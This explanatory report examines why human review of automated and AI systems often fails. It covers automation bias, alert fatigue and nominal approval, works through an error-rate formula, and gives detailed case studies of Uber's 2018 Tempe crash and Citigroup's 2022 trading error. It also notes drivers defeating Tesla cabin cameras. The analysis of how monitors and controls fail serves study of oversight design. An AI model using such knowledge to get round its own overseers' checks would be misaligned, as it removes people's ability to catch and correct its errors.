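# How human review of AI fails in regulated industries: cases from finance, health care, transport, drug manufacture and law

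## What human review of AI is meant to do, and how it can fail

In human review of AI, a person checks or supervises an automated system so that its mistakes do less harm. Banks, insurers and hospitals use it widely, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for action. By this definition, oversight is effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signing a form is not enough.

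A *human in the loop* must approve or decide before a system's output takes effect, as when an email program drafts a reply but sends it only after the user presses a button. A *human on the loop* watches while the system acts by itself and can step in, like a driver on cruise control with a foot near the brake. If the person does nothing, the output is held in the first case and stands in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set objectives and look at aggregate performance, so they see harm to any one individual late.

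An *anti-pattern* is a common design that looks like a safeguard but predictably fails in use. A familiar example is the box people tick to confirm that they have read a website's terms, which records every customer's consent even though customers read very little of them. Review of AI can fail in the same way and become *nominal review*, which an organisation records as having happened but which has no real chance of changing the outcome. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) applies the word "nominal" to pause buttons and approval prompts on AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

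### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for expecting trouble with human review comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

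People do both badly, partly because of automation. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades when the machine does the work every day. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation probably needs unusual action. They need a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but someone called in by an alarm hasn't had that time.

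Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system "an impossible task". A computer is given the job because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

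Bainbridge's argument draws on supporting studies but does not measure how often monitors fail. Part of it applies only to control rooms, since a loan officer reviewing a credit decision does not have to stabilize a physical process within seconds. Her points about monitoring apply better to AI review, although she had in mind computers that followed written rules. Many AI systems have no such rules, so a reviewer has less to check their decisions against. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to other standard remedies such as training and procedures. Slides hosted by NASA give a milder version, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, though transparency about the system can reduce those problems.

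### How attention and skill give way

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites research in which people who experienced real system failures during training showed less of the bias, so training may reduce it without preventing it. The bias is not simply laziness, since it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, as Sterz,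 Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's attention while watching a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Paying people to stay attentive can help, but in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Gérard Cachon explains that workers who expect to find nothing will cut their effort, and that motivating them to inspect properly costs more as the AI improves. Airport security has a more direct remedy, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software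 inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they caught them.

*Alert fatigue* is the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many that needed no action. The relevant measure is *positive predictive value*, the share of a system's alerts that are correct. At a value of 5%, a user sees 19 false alarms for every true one and soon learns that dismissing the alert is nearly always right. The user can dismiss a *soft block*, which is only a warning, but not a *hard block*, which stops the action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop looking closely at what they approve when they must approve one prompt after another.

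*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's own ability at a task after relying on a system to do it. It can stay hidden for years because, as Bainbridge noted, the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who still use skills that the next generation will never acquire. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, and add that newcomers who learn a job using an agent may not develop the judgement needed to correct it. Their work is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and users' own reports.

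Human review does not always fail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports to take further, at a time when the software was miscalculating some scores. The workers overrode the software more often when the displayed score was badly wrong, because they also used other information about the family.

### What a reviewer needs

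Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. *Causal power* means being able to change the system or its effects, and *epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see when and how to act. *Self-control* covers being awake, attentive and free to follow through on a decision. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. Passi and Singh use slightly different categories: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. For an organisation designing an overseer's job, these frameworks mean that the overseer needs information, time, competence and authority, and must not be penalised for using that authority.

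Reviewers need information besides the system's own answer. The call workers could correct bad scores because they had a second source. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a confident explanation can do little except agree. The EDPS warns that explanations may add false confidence, since they tend to clarify routine decisions rather than the unusual cases that the system handles poorly.

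Organisations often don't calculate how much time reviewers will have for each item, although this is easy to do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found the work ineffective and frustrating.

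A competent overseer knows the subject and how the particular system tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as what allows someone to meet the other conditions, but nobody in this literature thinks an overseer can do without it.

Reviewers may be allowed to override a system but have little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". For such cases, UK and EU data-protection law has a test of *meaningful human involvement*, which depends on whether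 a person really took part in the decision.

Informal penalties can also discourage overrides. If reviewers must file a report after every override but not after an acceptance, Sterz and colleagues expect fewer overrides, including fewer justified ones. A target for cases closed per day has the same effect. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many passed them through without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes the principle that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career.

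When these conditions are missing and something goes wrong, the reviewer is still the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which effective review requires, are also what make a person morally responsible. On that account, an organisation that withholds them from a reviewer also removes the grounds for blaming that reviewer.

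### When review reduces errors

Even a diligent reviewer reverses some correct decisions, and these new errors offset the ones they correct. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and corrects 100 of the errors, but also wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. That adds 98 new errors, so the total falls only from 200 to 198.

An auditor who looked only at the *override rate*, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, would see nothing wrong, because the reviewer changed 198 decisions, almost exactly as many as the system got wrong.

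The general condition follows directly. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. After review the error rate is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

This is lower than $e$ exactly when

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 49 and the reviewer manages 50. Put another way, more than half of the reviewer's reversals must be right, and here 100 out of 198 were. An organisation can test this by having someone re-examine a sample of reversals, without knowing the system's overall error rate. (The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions. Where a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another wrong figure, the condition is stricter.)

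The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. With the same reviewer and 10,000 decisions:

| System's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |

In the last row the reviewer is as good as before, and the review does net harm.

Real reviewers' rates vary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, which would lower $d$ as $e$ falls. Perhaps $f$ falls too, if people who trust the system reverse its decisions less often. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out a faint signal from noise. In such tasks $d$ and $f$ usually rise and fall together, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more good decisions.

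Errors also differ in what they cost, and review itself is not free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works this out for single items that software reads off a document. If an item is correct with probability $q$, an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and the item is still wrong after review with probability $r_H$, then accepting it at once has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$ and reviewing it has an expected loss of $c + r_H L$. Review is the better choice when

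$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

In the worked example, $q$ is 0.98 and $r_H$ is 0.0198, so the cost of a review, $c$, must be below 0.0002 of $L$, the loss from a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs 1,000 dollars, a review has to cost less than 20 cents. The result can be very different when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. For example, preventing 100 wrongful refusals of medical care might be well worth making 98 unnecessary payments.

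One remedy is to review fewer cases and choose them better. Suppose the system's confidence scores can pick out 1,000 decisions that contain 100 of the 200 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, they catch 50 errors and add 9, which reduces the total to 159 for a tenth of the work. This assumes the reviewer does as well on hard cases as on easy ones, which is doubtful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's output on low-confidence questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

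### How far the records can be trusted

Public knowledge of failed reviews comes from several kinds of record, some more reliable than others. Official accident investigation reports are usually the best source on what happened in a single case. Investigators can obtain logs, recordings and interviews, and bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board look for causes and do not decide who is liable. However, investigators study one event closely after its outcome is known, so hindsight can distort their judgment.

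Settled enforcement notices come next. A regulator with access to internal documents sets out the facts, and the firm accepts the outcome, often in return for a smaller penalty. The specific figures are generally safe to use, because a firm has little reason to accept invented facts. But the two sides may have negotiated the wording, and some firms settle without admitting anything. The regulator also describes what it needs to establish a breach and may leave out the rest.

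Press investigations vary more. The best rest on internal documents and interviews with named staff, and can reveal practices that no regulator has examined. But reporters cannot compel anyone to answer, and the people who talk to them are not a random sample of the workforce. Court pleadings, even detailed ones, are the weakest evidence of fact because they contain one side's allegations. A US judge who lets a lawsuit go ahead at an early stage assumes for that ruling that the factual allegations are true, without deciding whether they are. Documents and testimony that emerge later in the case can be much stronger evidence.

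Only a comparison of people with and without a system, or under different conditions of review, can show that the arrangement caused the errors. A good experiment is therefore better evidence of cause than any of the records above. But the rate at which people miss errors in a laboratory may differ a good deal from the rate in an office, because participants know they are being watched and researchers usually plant far more errors than a working system would make.

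Bainbridge also noted in 1983 that people who had gathered data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it. Some kinds of error are reported more readily than others, and people disagree about where an error began. Failed reviews are also reported unevenly. They come to light after a crash, a fine or a lawsuit, while a reviewer who catches a mistake seldom leaves a public record. A collection of failures can therefore show how review fails, but not how often.

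## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat while the car drove itself. Uber employed her to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. She was a human on the loop, meaning that the car would carry on if she did nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated for 20 months, with access to the car's sensor logs and to video of Vasquez. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash almost moment by moment.

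### From detection to impact

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car was travelling at 44 mph when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her from then until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
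|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
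| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; too late to steer around it, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends and an alert sounds as the software starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |

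The software predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along the lane. But each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Although Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or heading up the next lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because Uber had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the software's goals for pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only after classifying someone as a pedestrian consistently for long enough to measure their movement.

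When the software finally placed her in the car's path, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as one that required deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, to check that the hazard was real and to let the driver take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the driver when that second began. Once it had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, so Uber had left the worst emergencies almost entirely to the driver.

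The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. Like the one-second hold, the limit on how quickly braking could increase was a problem. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds were left when the software recognised the emergency. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts that time to 0.35 seconds.

An attentive driver would probably have done better. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The car was coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane, but even allowing for that, the NTSB concluded that someone watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

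### The job Uber gave the driver

Uber's operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, watch both the road and the software, and record unusual events. Until autumn 2017, a second person in the passenger seat did the recording. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more test cars. Vasquez had started her training as the second person. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work but pointed out that a lone operator had to look away from the road to use it. A lone operator also had no colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. Vasquez would have been very unlikely to stream a television show with someone in the next seat.

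The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 runs. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no help from the driver, the simulated car missed her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, also found in track tests that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially.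 After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

Uber knew that people might cross mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road where there was no crosswalk. But Uber had not built this hazard into the software's predictions, and with the Volvo system off, the operator was the only protection against it.

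Uber could check whether operators were watching the road, because each car had a camera pointing at the driver. Its rules also banned phones. But Uber told investigators that managers looked at the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and it could not document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy listed phone use while operating a car among the offences that led to dismissal. Without a count of the videos watched, the rate of violations cannot be calculated, but the 18 cases show that Vasquez was not the only operator using a phone and that Uber knew it had a problem. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's videos. She had received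 a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on criteria such as professionalism and initiative.

On the night of the crash, Vasquez spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look there lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data contradict this.

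The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Complacency differs slightly from the vigilance decrement, in which attention fades during a watch. The show was already playing before the car reached the public road. If complacency explains her behaviour, it had built up over earlier shifts, when she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She still responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the car warned her that the software was disengaging.

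### Probable cause and the courts

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of an adequate way to deal with their complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The Board also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

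The Board also criticised the Arizona Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight of testing. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement that they met some basic conditions. Uber's test cars had an operator on board, so the requirement didn't apply and Uber never submitted a statement. In effect, the state accepted the operator as the safeguard without asking what the operator could do or who checked that they were doing it.

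The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors separately charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

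Uber faced no criminal charge. The Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest, and she announced in March 2019 that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

One employee was convicted and the company was never charged, so the case looks like a textbook moral crumple zone. Elish developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) from earlier accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It applies when the person blamed had limited control. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains in its account of her work that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of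 the nearest operator.

Vasquez fits the description badly if the test is limited control. She could brake or steer at any moment, and either would have switched the software off at once. She had a clear view, had finished her training and, as far as investigators could tell, was not tired. She therefore had more or less the causal power, epistemic access and self-control that an effective overseer needs. But she was not paying attention, and that was her choice, since she had started a show before setting off. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed the lapse to complacency but also wrote that she knew the rule against phones. It is fair to blame her for breaking it.

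But her phone only partly explains the crash. Nobody would probably have been killed if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on, or if Vasquez had been watching the road. Either alone would likely have been enough, yet only Vasquez was prosecuted. Uber's part was arguably more predictable, because a company that has hundreds of people watching cars that rarely fail can expect some of them to look away, and Uber had already caught 18 who did. Much of the error in assigning blame was therefore the failure to blame the people who decided that nothing else would back up the driver.

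If Vasquez had spent those five seconds looking down at the tablet to record something, as her job sometimes required, the software would have behaved the same way and Herzberg would probably still have died. Vasquez would then have been a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense. Under Uber's arrangement, a driver would have ended up in that position sooner or later.

It is reasonable to object to applying the idea even this far, because a crumple zone is supposed to protect the system, and Uber's was not well protected. Arizona suspended its testing eight days after the crash. Uber stopped public-road testing everywhere for nine months, closed its Tempe operation and returned with a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. In its findings, the NTSB also criticized the company much more heavily than Vasquez. But the harm to Uber was commercial and reputational, and no particular manager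 bore it in the way that Vasquez bore a criminal record.

### Watching the watcher

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB said that adding the second operator and the monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight.

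A chime might not have saved Herzberg in the final seconds. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left her about three more to look up, understand the scene and brake. That is within the range the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had, but Vasquez would have started with no idea of what was in front of her. Monitoring would have been more useful earlier. The 26.5-second look would have set off the chime and a report to her supervisor about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. If she used her phone on earlier shifts, the system would probably have caught that too.

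Uber published no figures on whether operators became more attentive. Even a clean safety record on a one-mile loop at 25 mph would have meant little. A camera can measure where a driver's eyes are pointing, but not whether the driver has understood what is there.

Rules for test cars changed unevenly after the Tempe crash. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. Applicants for a permit had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and testing above 25 mph required either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one. Arizona had added no requirements for cars with an operator by November 2019, when the NTSB urged it to make developers apply for permission and submit a plan for managing inattention. The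 NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety assessments and to evaluate those assessments. At the time, NHTSA's guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers was reasonable and appropriate.

Ordinary drivers now do a version of Vasquez's job, without her training, in cars that steer and brake by themselves but need constant supervision. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver was engaged. The European Union has required newly approved car models to warn distracted drivers since July 2024. A United Nations regulation in force since September 2024 requires driver-assistance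 systems to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not.

In the United States the main test has been Tesla. Its Autopilot system keeps a car in its lane and maintains its speed, and its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Tesla says that both need a fully attentive driver. In 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

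The newer federal inquiries are mostly about the software. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating FSD in 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese news report, says that this is the last stage before a recall decision and that the investigation has identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened another inquiry in June 2026 after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside.

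On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on drivers sleeping in Teslas. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that his letter cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. According to Soha, some owners defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses or a folded banknote. Krishnamoorthi also objected that some cars respond to signs of drowsiness with a message telling the driver to stay focused while using FSD. He argued that a tired driver could read it as a suggestion to switch FSD on.

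Videos that people have chosen to post suggest that a determined driver can get around the monitoring, but they cannot be used to estimate how common sleeping at the wheel is or how many drivers the monitoring has woken. Uber's later arrangement had the advantage that a supervisor received each report and could act on it, whereas private drivers have no supervisor. Neither Tesla nor the regulators immediately responded to requests for comment on the letter.

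## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the pop-up with 711 alerts

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London set out to sell US$58 million of European shares and instead created an order for US$444 billion. The trading algorithm followed fixed, written rules and did not use machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI because the trader was a human in the loop and two regulators documented the approval step in unusual detail. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms. Both fined Citigroup's London trading company (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024; PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup settled with both and did not dispute the FCA's findings.

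### The wrong box

The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells clients products that track share prices and offsets its own risk by trading the underlying shares. That morning, a UK bank holiday, the desk received a request to sell futures on a world share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in prices, and the trader planned to sell shares to offset part of the European exposure. A spreadsheet tool that calculated how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

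PTE had one box for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the order's size in a PTE field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, and PTE used −1 as the price instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. With a price of −1, the field repeated the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign, so any mistake of this kind would have looked correct. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

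### Two screens in 40 seconds

At 08:56 a pop-up headed "Trade Limit Warning" appeared with 711 messages in a list. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, and reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes.

The most useful message was at the bottom. The order had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, which traders call its "wave notional". PTE could not display the total without price data, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." Most of the other soft warnings concerned individual stocks, where the order was worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30% of the usual daily trading volume.

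The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down. PTE cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block, then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" with the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". Orders began reaching Citigroup's trading system, CitiSmart, at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both screens in 40 seconds at most.

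Bad design explains why the trader dismissed the pop-up better than it explains why the trader accepted the confirmation screen. That screen was short, and it showed a total about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. Neither regulator explains why the trader accepted it. Alert fatigue, which researchers have measured in hospitals, is a plausible reason. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the Delta 1 desk said that traders frequently got the warning pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Someone who has dismissed it many times without harm may well treat the next screen as a formality too.

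In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders in its Europe, Middle East and Africa region had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE. Without that monitoring, a firm doesn't know how often traders override its warnings or how often the warnings are right, so it cannot tell whether traders are exercising judgement or just clicking through.

### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

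The regulators' figures for what Citigroup's systems blocked differ because they count at different stages.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on after the trader's approval | 291 | $196bn |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163bn |
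| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

The FCA's press announcement gives the blocked amount as $255 billion, which is the $248 billion stopped in PTE plus the $7 billion that CitiSmart did not accept. CitiSmart turned those seven orders away because data were missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, so $248 billion is the better measure of what the size limits achieved. (The last two rows add up to $1.4 billion less than $189 billion. That is the amount Citigroup actually sold, which may explain the gap, though the FCA does not say so.)

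PTE's hard blocks stopped any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion or containing more than 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. PTE had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never introduced it in London.

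The trading algorithm limited the damage by dividing each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares excluding the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the sales "coincided" with the drop and does not claim that they caused all of it.

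CitiSmart could also suspend trading in a stock whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 15%, CitiSmart suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

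### The people watching the orders

Two teams were supposed to notice a bad order once it was trading. The Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders, was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Because of planned leave, it handed its work to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went through. That desk mainly looked after orders from outside clients and did not normally monitor suspensions of internal orders.

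CitiSmart sent the covering desk 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The alerts did not stop anything, but staff could see on the monitoring screen that they all came from one trader. The desk did not raise the alerts with anyone. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were phoning other trading desks and reading newswires to find out what had caused the fall, although the evidence was in their own system. They learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

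A separate team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that the team should have received, and those 226 covered most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

One team therefore had hundreds of alerts and the other had eight. A single message giving the trader's name and the combined value of the orders would have been more useful to both teams. Citigroup had recognised part of this problem in 2018, when an internal review found that its monitoring tool needed to rank alerts by size.

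The trader found the mistake almost by accident, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. At 09:07, they opened a different system, which showed the desk's overall exposure. They expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose, but saw one of $800 million that would gain if prices fell, and it was growing quickly. They went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, roughly 15 minutes after entering it. The exposure screen worked as a check because it did not depend on the faulty price field and the trader knew what it should show.

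### Four years of warnings

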